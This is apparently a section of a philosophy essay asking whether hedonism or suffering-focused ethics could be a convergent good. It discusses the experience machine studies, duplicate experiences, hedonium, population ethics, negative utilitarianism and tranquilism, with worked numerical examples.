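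Duration raises a similar problem. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, points out that small animals with fast metabolisms, and perhaps future digital people, might experience time very differently from humans. Suppose a computer runs a blissful mind ten times faster than before, so that one hour on the clock feels like ten. The hour now contains ten times as much pleasure if felt time counts, but no more than before if clock time counts. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* treats this as an open question, and also asks about degrees of consciousness. Perhaps two pains of the same intensity can differ in how conscious they are.

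### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces his 1989 version, in which someone can enter for life and seem to write a great poem or to love and be loved in return. Users forget that they entered. Trustworthy aliens offer machines to everybody else, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and many philosophers have taken their refusal as proof that pleasure isn't the only thing that makes a life go well.

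Hedonism as Bentham understood it gives no reason to refuse life in the machine, since the pleasure feels the same. Some views close to hedonism give a different answer. The philosopher Fred Feldman has suggested that pleasure might count for more when the person is pleased about something true. Suppose a machine life contains 100 units of pleasure and a real life 60, and each unit based on an illusion counts for a fraction d of a real one. The machine life is then better if d is above 0.6. A being that set d at 0.9 would put everybody into machines and one that set it at 0.3 would not, though both would call themselves hedonists.

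The case against the machine depends heavily on what people say they would choose, so researchers have tested whether people refuse it for the reason Nozick gave. They might instead refuse because of status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice by telling American students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now unplug. He told some that their life outside was in a maximum-security prison, and others that it was a millionaire's life in Monaco.

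Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to avoid bias in either direction. He asked students to choose for a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed himself far more in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, repeated the question but made both of Boris's possible lives equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, then offered people a machine for themselves, and told a separate group that all their friends and relatives had already entered their own machines.

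| Study | Choice | People | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers 2013 | Nozick's original machine | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or go to prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or live in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers 2013 | Boris, happier in the machine | about 80 | 55% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
| Weijers 2018 | A machine for oneself | 140 | 42% |
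| Weijers 2018 | The same, with friends and family in theirs | 101 | 68% |

The Monaco result is stronger evidence against Nozick than the 87% figure, because anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to a real prison. Half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious, so something besides pleasure and reality must have influenced them. De Brigard thinks it was a preference for the status quo, and in *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025) he adds that aversion to risk may also affect such choices. However, the samples were small, and the philosopher Basil Smith pointed out in 2011 that leaving the machine would have meant losing everyone the students knew.

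Weijers's 2018 figures support Smith's suspicion. The share of people willing to enter a machine rose by 26 percentage points when their friends and family had already entered machines, even though they would meet only simulated versions of them inside. Many people who refuse the machine may care much more about keeping particular people in their lives than about reality itself. That counts in favour of love, which the parochiality test was supposed to exclude.

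Defenders of Nozick most often cite Rowland's result. When pleasure was equal, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris, and most of them explained that reality matters in itself. The survey did not include the answer "it makes no difference", which a convinced hedonist would give. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 said they would have chosen it. Even so, the preference might be very weak. Someone who is 99% sure that hedonism is true loses nothing by choosing reality when the pleasure is equal, and might gain something if hedonism is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the freebie problem.

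The Boris cases suggest that many people give reality some weight but will give it up for enough pleasure. Rowland calls this view pleasure-weighted non-hedonism, and it fits both the 55% and the 10%. The kind of unreality also matters. In *Nozick’s experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) also offered people a pill that produces pleasure. The pill changes how people feel without giving them a false picture of the world, and the encyclopedia reports that 53% accepted it, compared with 29% for the machine.

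Professional philosophers reject the machine more often than most of these groups. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran, about 13% said they would enter it and about 77% said they would not. Their expertise is not an obvious reason to trust their answers. When Guido Löhr tested philosophers on several versions of the case, they were only slightly more consistent than other people. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others ignored or embellished some part of the story. One philosopher refused, saying "I cannot ignore my husband and son", although the question was only about the philosopher's own good.

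That answer suggests a reply for hedonists who care about everyone. A doctor who enters the machine gains a blissful life but abandons her patients, so she may have to stay outside even if entering would be best for her. But this reply doesn't extend to the choice between whole worlds. If everybody had a safe place in a machine that maintained itself, an altruistic hedonist would have no further reason to keep anyone out.

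All the people in these studies were human and had grown up in what they took to be reality, so it is hard to tell what a being with a different history would choose. Evolution would give almost any animal a strong interest in the real world, because an animal would starve if it were content to imagine food. Other evolved beings may therefore share the human resistance to the machine, but they would have it whether or not contact with reality was good for its own sake.

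### A universe of copies

Suppose now that machines are acceptable and that engineers have found the most pleasant experience that a given amount of energy can produce. A civilisation that maximised total pleasure would apparently make as many copies of that experience as it could. MacAskill (2025) explains in *Better Futures*, a series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, that if every region of space contributes separately to the total, the best use of one region is also the best use of every similar region. Matter arranged in this way is usually called hedonium.

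Whether the copies add anything depends partly on how many experiences there are. In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) discusses two brains in exactly the same conscious state. He calls the view that there are two experiences Duplication, and the view that both brains produce a single experience Unification. The choice between these views matters when comparing the total bliss of 1,000 identical minds, with 10 units each, with that of 500 minds that all differ from one another, with 8 units each.

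| | 1,000 identical minds | 500 different minds |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 | 500 × 8 = 4,000 |
| Unification | 1 × 10 = 10 | 500 × 8 = 4,000 |

If Unification is true, a hedonist who has no interest in variety should still produce a great deal of it, since a new experience must differ at least slightly from all the others. But the differences could be as trivial as a thousand minds each seeing a slightly different shade of blue.

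Bostrom argues for Duplication. If someone copied a brain in severe pain, the copy would add no pain under Unification, so a hedonist would have no objection. It seems absurd that torturing a person could be harmless because an exact duplicate of the victim's brain state exists far away. If the universe is infinite, as it may be, every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere already. Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause pleasure or pain.

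He also argues from science. Astronomers measure the temperature of the background radiation left over from the Big Bang as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will get 3.1 by mistake, but far more will get 2.7 if that is the true figure, which is why our own reading is good evidence. If identical experiences counted only once, each possible experience of getting either reading would count once, however many observers had it, and the correct readings would no longer outnumber the mistaken ones.

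Arnold Zuboff was the only defender of Unification that Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap matching pieces between them until each brain has moved to the other end. At no point does a person seem to jump across the table, so Zuboff concluded that the person must have been at both ends from the start. Bostrom replies that two matching streams of experience could have existed throughout, whatever we conclude about the person.

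Bostrom's case for Duplication is strong, but part of it relies on value judgements. The copy of the tortured brain is disturbing because we already think that another pain would be bad. Bostrom accepts this connection and suggests that the meaning of Duplication may depend partly on its consequences for ethics and evidence. A hedonist who is unsure whether copies matter therefore can't settle the question by treating Duplication as a wholly neutral discovery.

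Nor does it follow from there being two experiences that they are worth twice as much as one. A commenter on the forum thread *are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life* accepted Bostrom's argument and still denied that there is an objective answer to whether one should prefer a second copy. For instance, each further copy might be worth 90% of the one before. The total value of n copies of a 10-unit experience is then

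10 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9),

which never quite reaches 100. A thousand copies would be worth just under 100, and the 500 different minds would still be worth 4,000.

Discounting identical copies this way seems reasonable for bliss but terrible for pain, since few people would say that the thousandth identical victim of torture hardly matters. Discounting only the pleasant copies would be one way of giving suffering extra weight.

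Experiences are harder to count when a mind is only partly copied. Bostrom imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind on copper wires. Engineers push a sheet of insulation down the middle of every wire and component until the machine has become two computers running the same program. The second experience appears when the halves can no longer affect each other, even though they are still side by side. Thicker wires alone would not have added an experience. If the insulation leaks a little, Bostrom argues, there can be a fractional number of experiences, more than one but fewer than two. A civilisation that wanted to maximise pleasure would need to know how to count these experiences before it designed its computers, because the same copper might hold one blissful mind or many.

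### Variety, and a way back for love

A hedonist has an ordinary reason to value variety, which is that people get bored. The tenth identical dinner in a row gives less pleasure than the first. Skyrms and Narens make a similar point about the order of a meal. Someone who prefers the starter before the main course does so because each course is less pleasant in the wrong order, not because they care about the order of pleasures as such.

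If pleasure is the only good, variety is only a means to it, and a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do without variety. Engineers could build minds that never get bored, or erase each memory before repetition dulls the pleasure. They could also copy a single experience that includes the joy of novelty, so that a billion identical minds each enjoy the same discovery as if nobody had made it before.

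Wei Dai asked whether the convergent good includes variety for its own sake. If it does, a universe of copies lacks something even though no mind in it is bored. MacAskill lists this among the ways a future could go badly wrong without anyone noticing. Everyone in that future might be as happy as possible, but if diversity matters, it would still have lost almost all its potential value.

Someone who holds this is probably no longer a hedonist. Each mind feels only its own pleasure, and none feels the variety of the whole collection. The value would belong to a pattern, as in Moore's view that a whole can be worth more than its parts. A strict hedonist would have to reject that, whereas Dai's "something like" hedonism allows it.

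Variety also reduces total pleasure, by an amount that depends on how far the best experience exceeds the others. If the second best is half as pleasant, giving half of the universe to it reduces total pleasure by a quarter. Some evidence suggests that the gaps are large. In a 2023 survey that MacAskill cites, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. He also quotes Dostoevsky, who wrote that "one could give up ten years of life" for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy. Both reports depend on people's ability to judge how many times more intense one experience is than another, and MacAskill suspects that Dostoevsky was exaggerating.

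If variety is worth what must be given up for it, companionate love could be included again as one source of that variety. The warmth of a long friendship feels different from the thrill of a discovery or the pleasure of a hot bath, so a universe without it would contain one fewer kind of good experience. Its origin in mammals would no longer count against it. A feeling that only one species could have developed might even add more variety than one that every species has.

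But love would gain very little on these terms. It would count towards the good in the same way as the favourite pleasures of bees, or of creatures that have never cared for anyone. A few loving couples might supply all the variety that love can add, and the rest of the universe could be filled with something else. Even the couples might not need each other, because if only the feeling counts, a machine could give the warmth of a forty-year marriage to someone who had never met another person. The friends and relatives whom Weijers's subjects were reluctant to lose would have no special importance.

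### How many, and who

Civilisations that agreed on all of this would still have to choose how many minds to create. The total view adds up everyone's happiness, and the average view divides that sum by the number of individuals. Critical-level views, which MacAskill also describes, count only each individual's happiness above some positive level and subtract any shortfall below it. An example with a critical level of 5 compares a small world of 1,000 minds with 90 units of happiness each to a large world of 100,000 minds with 2 units each.

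| View | Small world | Large world | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 90,000 | 200,000 | Large |
| Average | 90 | 2 | Small |
| Critical-level | 85,000 | −300,000 | Small |

The best argument for the total view is that a happy life is a good thing to add to any world, and it doesn't become less good because many others already exist. But the view also implies, as Parfit notoriously pointed out, that any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives would be worse than some far larger population whose lives are barely worth living.

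The average view avoids this, and it matches the common belief that a society does well when its members do well, however many there are. Parfit objected to this view too. It implies that if Adam and Eve had wonderful lives, adding a billion billion people with lives almost as good would make things worse, because it would lower the average. Adding miserable people can also count as an improvement, since a newcomer with −80 units raises the average if everyone else has −90.

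The average view would also be hard to apply for beings scattered across a universe. Suppose a civilisation can found a colony whose members will have 40 units of happiness each. The colony makes the universe better if all other beings average 30 units, but worse if they average 50. To tell which, the civilisation would have to know how happy everyone is in galaxies it can never observe. On the total view, it would need to know only that the colonists will be happy and that the colony will do no harm elsewhere.

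On some views, the value of a world also depends on where one individual ends and another begins. Imagine 1,000 hours of experience, each containing one unit of pleasure. If they all belong to one mind and the critical level is 5 units per lifetime, the world is worth 995. If a computer instead creates a new mind each hour and shuts it down at the end, every life falls 4 units short and the world is worth −4,000. Average happiness per life falls from 1,000 to 1, while the total view values both worlds at 1,000. MacAskill expects that many digital minds might live only long enough to complete a single task, so cases like this may actually occur.

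All these sums assume a common unit, which Skyrms and Narens say we don't have. They propose multiplying people's pleasures instead of adding them. In one of their examples, Adam and Eve share new fruit in the Garden of Eden. One way of sharing it gives Adam 1 unit of pleasure and Eve 20, and another gives them 5 each. The unequal shares have the larger sum, 21 to 10, but the equal shares have the larger product, 25 to 20. If we measure Eve's pleasure in a unit half as large, both products double, so the equal shares still have the larger one.

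This method is ingenious but of limited use to a hedonist. When everybody is in pain, it ranks giving Adam 1 unit of pain and Eve 20 as the better outcome, because a product of 20 is less than one of 25. When some people have pleasure and others pain, Skyrms and Narens can find no sensible rule that works. The method also fails when the number of people changes. A new life worth 2 doubles the product and a new life worth 0.5 halves it, yet these could be the same life measured in different units. So the choice between total and average happiness makes sense only if some way of comparing minds, such as Edgeworth's, works.

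The remaining issue is whether it matters whose happiness it is. Suppose a civilisation could painlessly replace its 1,000 citizens, who each have 50 units of happiness ahead of them, with 1,000 new beings who would each have 60. Total and average future happiness would both rise by a fifth. Many people would object that the citizens would lose everything and that nobody would have been harmed if the new beings had never existed. People who give this objection weight think happiness matters because it is good for the particular people who have it. On the impersonal view, people matter because somebody has to experience happiness, so the exchange is an improvement.

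Which pleasures a selfish hedonist should pursue depends on what makes a future experience his own. If a procedure would destroy his body and create two blissful duplicates, he might be about to enjoy himself twice over or about to die, and knowing exactly how pleasant the duplicates' lives will be doesn't tell him which. Zuboff concluded from the operating-table case and other arguments that there is only one person in all conscious life. If he were right, this difficulty would disappear, and selfish and altruistic hedonism would recommend the same thing, since every pleasure would belong to the same person. Hardly anyone believes this, but it shows how much a selfish version of the good would depend on the theory of personal identity.

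### Which choices facts could settle

Research could settle part of the measurement problem. Experiments can show how finely a creature distinguishes its pleasures, and might one day show how fast time passes for it. If intensity is a real feature of experience that different minds share, there is a fact about whether an octopus enjoys its food more than a person does, even if nobody ever finds out. If there is no such shared feature, any weighting of octopus pleasure against human pleasure is a value judgement. Once we know how fast time passes for a creature, choosing whether to measure its pleasure in felt time or clock time is also a value judgement.

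Science can settle less about the experience machine. Engineers could discover whether a simulated friendship feels exactly like a real one, and psychologists could remove every bias from their surveys. But if the two friendships feel the same, whether the real one is better is purely a value judgement. The question of how many experiences a set of identical brains has seems more factual, though Bostrom's own argument draws partly on ethics. How much to value repeated experiences is also a value judgement.

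Facts could make the choice between total and average happiness less urgent. If the happiest possible minds also needed the least energy to run, a civilisation could maximise both by filling its galaxy with them. If many mildly happy minds could run on the energy that one ecstatic mind needs, the two goals would conflict, and no further measurement would settle which to choose. A theory of personal identity might establish whether a duplicate is the same person as the original, but not whether happiness is worth more when it belongs to someone who already exists.

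The value judgements are a particular difficulty for hedonism as a convergent good. A creature might learn that pleasure is good by feeling it, but it could not learn this way whether a second, identical hour of pleasure in another mind would double the good, or whether a thousand such hours would be better in one life or in a thousand lives. Beings who agreed that pleasure is good would need another way to agree on these questions. If there is none, they might converge on the goodness of pleasure and still have no way to choose between a galaxy of identical bliss and a galaxy of long and varied lives.

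## Giving priority to suffering

Someone who gives priority to relieving suffering would judge a galaxy by how much suffering it contained, and might prefer one with nobody in it. Some of these views are far more extreme than others, and Wei Dai ranked them just below hedonism.

### Four views and one world

In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes four forms of the theory. Let h be the total happiness in a world and s the total suffering, both measured in the same unit.

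- **Absolute:** only suffering counts, so the value of a world is −s.
- **Lexical:** suffering always comes first. The world with less suffering is better, and happiness only breaks ties.
- **Threshold:** happiness can make up for suffering until the suffering passes some level T. Beyond T, no amount of happiness is enough.
- **Weighted:** each unit of suffering counts for w units of happiness, where w is more than 1, so the value of a world is h − ws.

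In classical utilitarianism, w is 1 because happiness and suffering count equally. We can compare the views by asking whether an empty world would be better than one with 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. For the threshold rows, we assume that suffering below T counts one for one.

| View | Value of the inhabited world | Better world |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, w = 1 | 100 − 10 = 90 | Inhabited |
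| Weighted, w = 10 | 100 − 100 = 0 | Neither |
| Weighted, w = 20 | 100 − 200 = −100 | Empty |
| Threshold, T = 15 | 100 − 10 = 90 | Inhabited |
| Threshold, T = 5 | Too much suffering to make up for | Empty |
| Lexical | No single number | Empty |
| Absolute | −10 | Empty |

If the inhabitants had 1,000 units of happiness, their world would be better than an empty one on the weighted view, unless w were above 100. On the absolute and lexical views, the empty world would still be better, no matter how happy the inhabitants were.

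Many people who spend their lives fighting suffering hold none of these views. They set w at 1 and think that relieving pain usually does more good than adding pleasure for the same effort. Ord finds that reasonable and expects almost every classical utilitarian to agree. But this belief is about what people can achieve on Earth now, and a convergent good would have to cover other places and times.

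### Why other beings might agree

Someone who enjoyed an evening may wonder afterwards whether it was worth anything, but someone who had a kidney stone is much less likely to wonder whether it was bad. *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (Mathison 2018), a doctoral thesis on what makes lives go badly, cites several philosophers who noticed this difference. C. D. Broad was more inclined to believe that pain is evil than that pleasure is good. G. E. Moore thought pain was a far worse evil than pleasure is a good. Roger Crisp remarks that many people find hedonism more plausible as an account of what is bad for us than of what is good for us.

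Someone can be more confident that suffering is bad than that happiness is good without thinking that suffering matters more. Suppose a reader has a credence of 0.9 that suffering is bad and 0.5 that happiness is good, and would weigh the two equally if both claims were true. The expected value of a world is then 0.5h − 0.9s, so the reader will act like someone who sets w at 1.8. The extra weight comes from the reader's doubts about happiness. Beings who had discovered the convergent good might have no such doubts, and their w could be 1.

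We also have fewer choices to make about the badness of pain than about the goodness of pleasure. Many people think that a simulated friendship is worth less than a real one, but, as the philosopher L. W. Sumner observed, physical pain is as bad inside the experience machine as outside it. Similarly, discounting identical copies seemed reasonable for bliss but not for torture. So beings who could not agree on the best use of a galaxy might still agree to keep suffering out of it.

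Magnus Vinding offers another reason in *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, written for the Center for Reducing Suffering, a group that argues for giving priority to suffering. He compares failing to create happiness that nobody needs to a "victimless" crime. As far as we know, Mars has no inhabitants, and nobody grieves for the happiness missing there, but we would be horrified to learn that it had inhabitants in agony.

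The philosopher David Benatar uses a similar asymmetry to argue that it is wrong to have children. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Mathison points out that this concerns people who might never exist. Once someone exists, missing out on pleasure can harm her, as when a stranger prevents a blind woman from recovering her sight. The Martian example may therefore show only that we have no duty to create happy beings, and a view about the ethics of creating them could explain that without giving pain more weight than pleasure.

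Karl Popper's version concerned people who already exist. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he held that a person in pain has a direct moral claim on our help, but that someone already doing well has no similar claim to be made happier. Ord replies that the two people also differ in another way, since the one in pain is worse off overall. He suggests comparing a very fortunate person who has a minor pain with a wretched person to whom we could give some happiness. Anyone who would rather help the wretched person may care more about the worst off than about suffering as such.

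Popper was not a utilitarian of any kind. Ord reads Popper's remark as a rule of thumb for public policy, but Vinding argues in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord’s “Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian”* that Popper meant it as a general moral claim. Even if Vinding is right, a duty to relieve suffering first doesn't settle how bad suffering is, just as a lifeguard's duty to rescue swimmers rather than entertain them doesn't settle how valuable entertainment is.

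### Tranquilism

Lukas Gloor's tranquilism is the view that happiness is valuable only as relief. Gloor set it out in a 2017 essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with very bad futures. On this view, a moment is as good as it can be for someone when they have no craving for things to be different. A contented afternoon is then as good, minute for minute, as a religious ecstasy. Tranquilism also differs from the view that only frustrated preferences are bad, because a person feels a craving, while a preference can be frustrated without anyone noticing.

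A utilitarian who accepts tranquilism values the example world at −10, the same value the absolute view gives it. She thinks no experience is better than an untroubled one, so the 100 units of happiness should not have been counted as adding value. She can therefore reach −10 without claiming that happiness matters less than suffering.

Epicurus held a similar view, that pleasure reaches its limit once all pain is gone. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, reports that he can't detect anything above neutral in his own experience. After major accomplishments he has felt mainly relief, with some excitement about what he would do next. Vinding also cites Roger Thisdell, a meditator who has experienced unusually intense bliss and still denies that pleasure is a positive state. Vinding says that people in many traditions of careful introspection have reached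 similar conclusions.

That looks like a small example of the convergence we are asking about. But people who train for years to let go of craving are likely to describe their best moments as free of it, and they are all human.

Some pleasures are also hard to explain as relief. Suppose a woman is reading happily when she smells rain. Her afternoon seems to get better, although nothing was wrong with it. A tranquilist has to say either that she was slightly bored or tense without realising it, or that her afternoon did not improve. Knutsson thinks the dispute may come down to how people choose to label their experiences, and he is unsure what more anyone can say. If humans can't settle the matter by introspection, we can't be confident that aliens would all settle it in Gloor's favour.

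### Is pain worse than an equal pleasure is good?

Mathison accepts that pleasure is good but argues that pain is worse than equally intense pleasure is good. This claim makes sense only if intensity is different from value. One possible measure of intensity, which he takes from Thomas Hurka, is how little attention a pain or pleasure leaves for anything else. The comparison is also easier if pain and pleasure belong on one scale, and in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* Ole Martin Moen argues that they are opposite sides of a single dimension.

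Jamie Mayerfeld, whose work Mathison builds on, imagined a drug that produces pleasure as intense as the pain that anaesthetics prevent. If pain and pleasure were symmetrical, the drug would be as important a discovery as anaesthesia, and Mayerfeld thinks hardly anyone would say it was. Mathison shares the intuition but sees another explanation. Humans have no pleasure as intense as the pain of surgery without anaesthetic, so readers who try to picture one probably picture something weaker.

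To avoid this problem, he compares pains with pains and pleasures with pleasures. Mayerfeld would rather live a whole life of loneliness and deprivation than spend 12 hours under extreme torture. Mathison finds the equivalent claim about pleasure much less compelling, since he would not choose 12 hours of euphoria over a lifetime of mild pleasures. He concludes that the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity, and that the goodness of pleasure does not.

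The argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one Mathison draws. Suppose a pleasure of intensity i has a value of i, and a pain of intensity i has a badness of i²/10. At intensity 50, the pain has a badness of 250 and is five times as bad as the pleasure is good. At intensity 10, they are equal. At intensity 5, the pain has a badness of 2.5, half the value of the pleasure. So his test can show that agony is worse than equally intense bliss is good, but leave open whether the same is true of a stubbed toe and an equally intense treat. If he is right about agony, no fixed w is correct, because the proper weight rises with intensity.

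The result also depends on how we measure intensity. Suppose we measure a pain's intensity by how long someone would accept a milder pain in its place, as we did earlier with the walk and the dancing. Then preferring the bleak life shows only that torture is extremely intense.

### What evolution explains

The worst human pains seem to be stronger than the best human pleasures, and Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest an evolutionary reason in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments may lose any chance of further offspring. It can't gain as much by eating or mating for the same length of time, because starving takes weeks and a minute of mating produces few young on average. Evolution may therefore have made the pain of injury more urgent, second for second, than any pleasure.

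This explains why people fear torture more than they long for ecstasy, but it doesn't support a w above 1. If the worst pain has an intensity of 100 and the best pleasure 20, an hour of that pain outweighs an hour of that pleasure for a classical utilitarian too. The explanation also weakens the evidence for a moral asymmetry, because selection would have led people to feel that pain matters more whether or not it does. Philosophers make debunking arguments against intuitions that arise this way.

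Imagine an intelligent species whose members regrow lost limbs within a day and mate only once, during a single hour of their lives. A wound would do them little harm, but missing that hour would leave them without descendants, so their injuries might only itch and their mating might bring more joy than any human has felt. If they reasoned from their own experience as Mayerfeld does from his, they might decide that pleasure matters more than suffering and regard human views about suffering as parochial.

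Shulman and Bostrom think designers could remove the difference by engineering minds that experience pleasures as rewarding as the worst torments are unpleasant. It is unclear whether such minds could manage without pain. *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, an essay from Reducing Suffering, asks why animals feel both instead of only degrees of pleasure, but expresses great confusion about the answer.

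Vinding replies that if future minds compete as animals have, intense suffering may remain a useful way to motivate them. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about how much suffering there will be. He also argues that evolution gave people a strong bias towards staying alive almost no matter what, which would incline them to believe that life's pleasures make up for its pains. This bias is real and probably powerful, so evolution gives us reason to distrust our intuitions on both sides.

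His best reply is that some people still find suffering more important when they compare it with a clearly more intense pleasure. A difference in range can't explain that judgement. But the same history that made pain strong may also have made people give it priority at every strength, so the judgement is still weak evidence about what a being with another history would think.

### Are bliss and agony equally cheap?

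Once engineers can build minds to order, the amount of pleasure or pain they can produce from given resources may matter more than what animals can feel. According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry, Carl Shulman coined the words "hedonium" and "dolorium", its painful counterpart, in a March 2012 blog post. He expected the greatest number of units of pleasure that a joule of energy can produce to equal the greatest number of units of pain, "by symmetry".

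Suppose that a civilisation tries to fill its galaxy with hedonium, but that a share p of its energy produces dolorium by accident. The value of each joule is

(1 − p)H − wpD.

If p is 1% and H and D are both 1, the value is 0.99 − 0.01w, and the project is worthwhile unless w is above 99. If the same resources can produce ten times as much pain as pleasure, D is 10, and the project is no longer worthwhile once w is above 9.9. Making pain easier to produce has the same effect on the result as giving it more moral weight, because only the product of D and w appears in the formula.

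For this reason, Knutsson (2017) objects to using choices between hedonium and dolorium to tell classical utilitarians from negative-leaning ones. Two people may refuse the same project, one because she thinks pain matters more and the other because he thinks it takes less energy to produce. Knutsson also doubts that Shulman's equation has a clear meaning. To say whether a joule produces more fear than pride, we would first have to decide what counts as one unit of each, and he thinks pleasure and pain raise the same difficulty. Even if units existed, an efficient machine might produce many faint pains, so equal efficiency would not imply that the worst pain is no more intense than the best pleasure.

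We could define units of happiness and suffering by the physical resources needed to produce them. A forum contributor called Benthamite proposes building the happiest possible brain from a certain number of particles and calling its state one unit of happiness. The worst possible brain made from the same number of particles would define the unit of suffering. These units give "suffering counts double" a definite meaning. But if we define the units by energy in the same way, H and D are equal by definition, so Shulman's symmetry is not a finding about the world. To find out whether pain takes less energy to produce than pleasure, we would need to measure both in some other way, such as by attention.

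### The world destroyer

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart named negative utilitarianism and raised the best-known objection to it. If only suffering counts, someone who could kill everybody painlessly ought to do so, because the dead don't suffer. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised the same problem for his own theory three years earlier.

Knutsson answers that classical utilitarianism faces a similar objection, because it implies that someone should kill everybody if replacing them with other beings would produce a greater balance of happiness over suffering. In the next table, the beings who replace the people in our example world have 130 units of happiness and 30 of suffering.

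| View | Leave everyone alone | Kill everyone | Kill and replace everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, w = 1 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Weighted, w = 2 | 80 | 0 | 70 |
| Absolute | −10 | 0 | −30 |

In this example, the classical view implies that the population should be replaced, and the absolute view implies that it should go extinct. The weighted view implies that no one should be killed, though with other figures it would also support killing. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, agrees that many of the common objections to it have counterparts against the classical theory.

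Knutsson goes further and finds the classical utilitarian's killing more objectionable. People accept some killing to prevent harm, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker, but not killing to make room for someone happier. These examples don't justify what the world destroyer does, though. The vet spares the animal an unbearable life, and the officer shoots the person who is about to do harm. Most of the world destroyer's victims aren't dangerous, and they aren't better off dead unless we already accept that their happiness counts for nothing.

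The parallel also becomes much weaker if nobody has to be killed. Suppose people gradually have fewer children and die contented, while happier beings take their place. Knutsson quotes the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who looks forward to something like this, and many readers may find it attractive. Now suppose nobody takes their place. On the absolute view, this is still better than any future, however wonderful, in which one person has a headache. That judgement is about what is good, not what anyone may do, so a separate rule against killing wouldn't make it easier to accept.

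Classical utilitarianism also has a troubling implication of this kind. If torturing one person causes 1,000,000 units of suffering, the theory implies that the torture is worth inflicting to give 2,000,000 happy people one more unit of pleasure each. Vinding considers implications like this much worse than an empty world. Setting w at 3 would forbid this trade, but would still permit the torture if there were 4,000,000 happy people.

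### Ord's criticisms and the replies

Ord imagines a utopia without suffering, where something threatens to reduce people's pleasures to piped music and potatoes. On the absolute view, this loss would not matter, because nobody would suffer either way. On the lexical view, the utopia is better, but it would be right to give up everything except the music and potatoes to prevent one inhabitant from pricking her thumb while smelling a rose.

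A tranquilist would say that people who are content with potatoes have lost nothing, and that if they miss the old life, their longing counts as suffering. Knutsson adds that in real life happier people tend to suffer less, so a negative utilitarian would seldom have reason to give up happiness. That is a fair reply about humans, but a civilisation that designed its own minds could build some that were ecstatic and others that were barely pleased, none of them suffering, and the absolute view would give it no reason to prefer either group.

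Ord argues against the weighted view that w has no clear meaning. If we measure happiness and suffering by their moral importance, a unit of one matters as much as a unit of the other by definition, so w is 1. If we measure them by how much they contribute to a person's own well-being, the weighted view can make everybody worse off. Suppose each member of a group would accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, and be better off for it. If w is 3, the exchange is worth 10 − 15 = −5 for each person on the weighted view, so we ought to prevent it.

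Mathison's account avoids both difficulties. He measures pleasure and pain by intensity, which is distinct from both moral importance and well-being, and he counts the extra weight of pain as part of how good or bad an experience is for the person. If pain does three times as much harm as pleasure of the same intensity does good, the exchange leaves everybody worse off, and preventing it would benefit them.

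But a hiker who gladly accepts sore feet for a view from the summit might then be wrong about her own good. We could avoid that by setting the weight w according to the trade-offs people willingly make. Hikers make different trade-offs, however, and other species would probably differ more, so each being would have its own weight. A convergent good would need to specify one weight for everyone or explain why the weight should vary.

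Defenders also criticize how Ord presents his case. Knutsson (2016) says that the essay makes strong claims without directing readers to published work that disputes them. Ord writes that, to his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher has supported negative utilitarianism. Vinding names several who have endorsed it or something like it. He adds that many more, including Schopenhauer, Moore and Mayerfeld, have accepted some asymmetry between happiness and suffering without being negative utilitarians. That asymmetry could be part of the convergent good even if the rest of negative utilitarianism were not.

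### The jump at the threshold

The threshold view fits a common reaction to the worst suffering. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, holds that no amount of fun could justify the horrors of Auschwitz. Yet few people would give up a utopia to prevent a pinprick. Ord suspects that the word "justify" affects the reaction to the Auschwitz example, because it suggests that someone caused the horrors to produce the fun.

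His main objection is that suffering varies smoothly. Imagine a series of pains that runs from a pinprick to extreme agony in 1,000 barely noticeable steps. If each pain is 1% worse than the one before, the agony is

1.01^1000 ≈ 21,000

times as bad as the pinprick. That is a large number but a finite one. If one happy year makes up for a pinprick, and each further year adds as much value as the last, about 21,000 happy years make up for the agony. To avoid this, a defender of the threshold can say that at some step a barely noticeable increase makes the pain infinitely worse. Ord runs a similar argument on the number of people in pain, where one more pinprick would have to make all the difference.

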